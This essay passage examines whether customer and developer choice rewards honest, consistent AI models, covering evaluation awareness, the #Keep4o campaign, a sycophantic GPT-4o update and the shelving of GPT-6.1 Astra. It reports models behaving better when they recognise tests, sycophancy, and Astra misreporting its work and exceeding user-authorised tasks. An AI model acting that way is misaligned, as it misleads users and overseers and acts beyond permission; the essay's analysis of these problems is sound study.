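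A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of ordinary occasions but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would measure that 0.5% more precisely but bring it no closer to 5%, because the model would still recognise nine in ten of them. The teachers at May's Manhattan school had the same difficulty, since hardly anyone cheated while the teachers watched closely.

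Petrova and Burden tested models for "evaluation awareness", and the average score was 4.83 out of 5. A high score means the judge saw good behaviour in the scenarios. But the scenarios were also tests, so the result can't establish how the models behave elsewhere.

A developer learns more from a model's misconduct in a test than from its good conduct, because a model that lies to its testers has at least shown that it will sometimes lie. Even this evidence is imperfect, since a model may treat an obviously artificial situation as a game. Conduct in ordinary use is better evidence, and users see a great deal of it.

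### Users who want the old model back

Users can accept or refuse a whole model, much as people do with partners, and they notice when its personality changes. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight. Users campaigned under the slogan #Keep4o, and within about a day OpenAI had restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology. Users protested again in February 2026, when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o permanently, and some called it the only model that still felt human.

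These users wanted a familiar and warm companion. Their preference gives a company a reason to keep a model's personality stable, but not necessarily to make it honest. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model, GPT-4o, for sycophancy in April 2025. Lambert notes that OpenAI had tuned that update on users' thumbs-up ratings, and that trials comparing it with the previous version on real users hadn't revealed the problem.

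The #Keep4o campaign also doesn't show that people leave a model that has deceived them. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after they learned of a deception and compare them with users of a rival model over the same period. Otherwise, a price cut or a better competitor could explain why users left.

People may also hold one model's misconduct against other models. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that behaved immorally. In both cases, they thought worse of that assistant and of similar assistants in general. In a second experiment, with named individuals, participants still thought worse of other AIs after one AI misbehaved, but no longer thought worse of other people after one person did.

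This pooling weakens the pressure to behave well. A card cheat who also loses his business and his neighbours' help bears the whole loss himself. If a deceptive model costs the industry £10 million in sales and five companies share the loss equally, the company responsible loses only £2 million, and the other four lose the rest, however honest their own models are.

The company, not the model, loses the customers. If false test reports also cost it customers for legal work, it has a reason to make the model honest in both. User choice can therefore favour consistent models even if the models have no stake in their own reputations, but the company's incentive is only as strong as its fear of being found out.

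### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also reject a model before any customer sees it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

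The model had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a job is finished. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had also tried to use outside tools even when that could create safety risks.

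This was selection on character in a fairly strict sense, because OpenAI rejected a capable model for being unreliable, like a chooser who won't accept any amount of one quality in place of another. The evidence was also stronger because the misconduct appeared in tests, where a model that recognised them would have had most reason to behave. But the case counts somewhat against the unity of good qualities. Persistence and restraint are both good in an assistant, and Astra became more persistent but lost some of its restraint. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it difficult to balance the two.

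OpenAI still plans to find out what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. This is closer to partner control than to partner choice, as if Ada kept Ben off the hayfield until he improved instead of turning to Dan. Unlike Ada, a developer can also alter its partner's dispositions directly. Whether that produces a more honest model or one that merely passes the same tests depends on how well the tests represent everything else the model will do.

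### What developers say they want

Anthropic has published the most explicit statement on consistency in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude. The company allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting but asks it to keep the same values and personality. It also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it, and to almost never lie directly to anyone.

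The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instead describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and ranks whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. Lambert likes this format because users can tell whether a behaviour that annoys them is intended or a fault. A model that followed such rules perfectly would be consistent wherever they applied, but a model whose developer had succeeded in giving it a settled character might also behave well in situations the rules don't cover.

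Some critics say that developers other than Anthropic have put hardly any effort into giving their models a coherent character. On this view, they train a model to be friendly, defer to users and double-check its work without asking what sort of person would do all three. The critics speculate that this person may be an anxious people-pleaser, which could explain why some of Google's Gemini models have written long passages of self-reproach.

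Outsiders can't easily check this criticism. Lambert points out that one company may work hard to make its model follow a mediocre document, while another barely follows an excellent one. The two best models in Petrova and Burden's tests were Anthropic's, which fits the critics' view. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was close behind, at 4.53 against 4.66, so writing a character the way Anthropic does doesn't seem to be the only way to get good results.

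### Few candidates, and other things to consider

Selection among models has far fewer candidates to choose from than natural selection did. If conduct is normally distributed across models, a customer who always chose the best-behaved of three would on average get one 0.85 standard deviations better than the typical model. If she gave equal weight to conduct, price and ability, and these were unrelated, the gain in conduct would fall to about 0.49 standard deviations. Customers who can hardly judge conduct would gain even less.

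In Petrova and Burden's sample, the more capable models usually behaved better, so customers who cared only about ability would often have got better conduct too. They can't rely on this, since GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest.

The models may also be too alike for choice to matter much. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked ten models for advice on dilemmas that divided people, and took one answer from each. On average, at least 83% of the models gave the same advice, compared with about 62% if each had chosen by tossing a coin. Someone who leaves one model because of its advice is therefore likely to get the same advice from the next. Models differ far more under pressure, as the range of Petrova and Burden's scores shows, but few customers test them that way before choosing.

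Chatbots have also gone through only a few generations since 2022. A company may train its next model largely from scratch, so it often carries over data, written principles and staff experience rather than weights. But developers can study one failure and deliberately change the next model, so a single rejection may alter a model's character more than many generations of small advantages would. Developers also decide which candidates reach the market. Customers never had the chance to choose or refuse GPT-6.1 Astra, for example.
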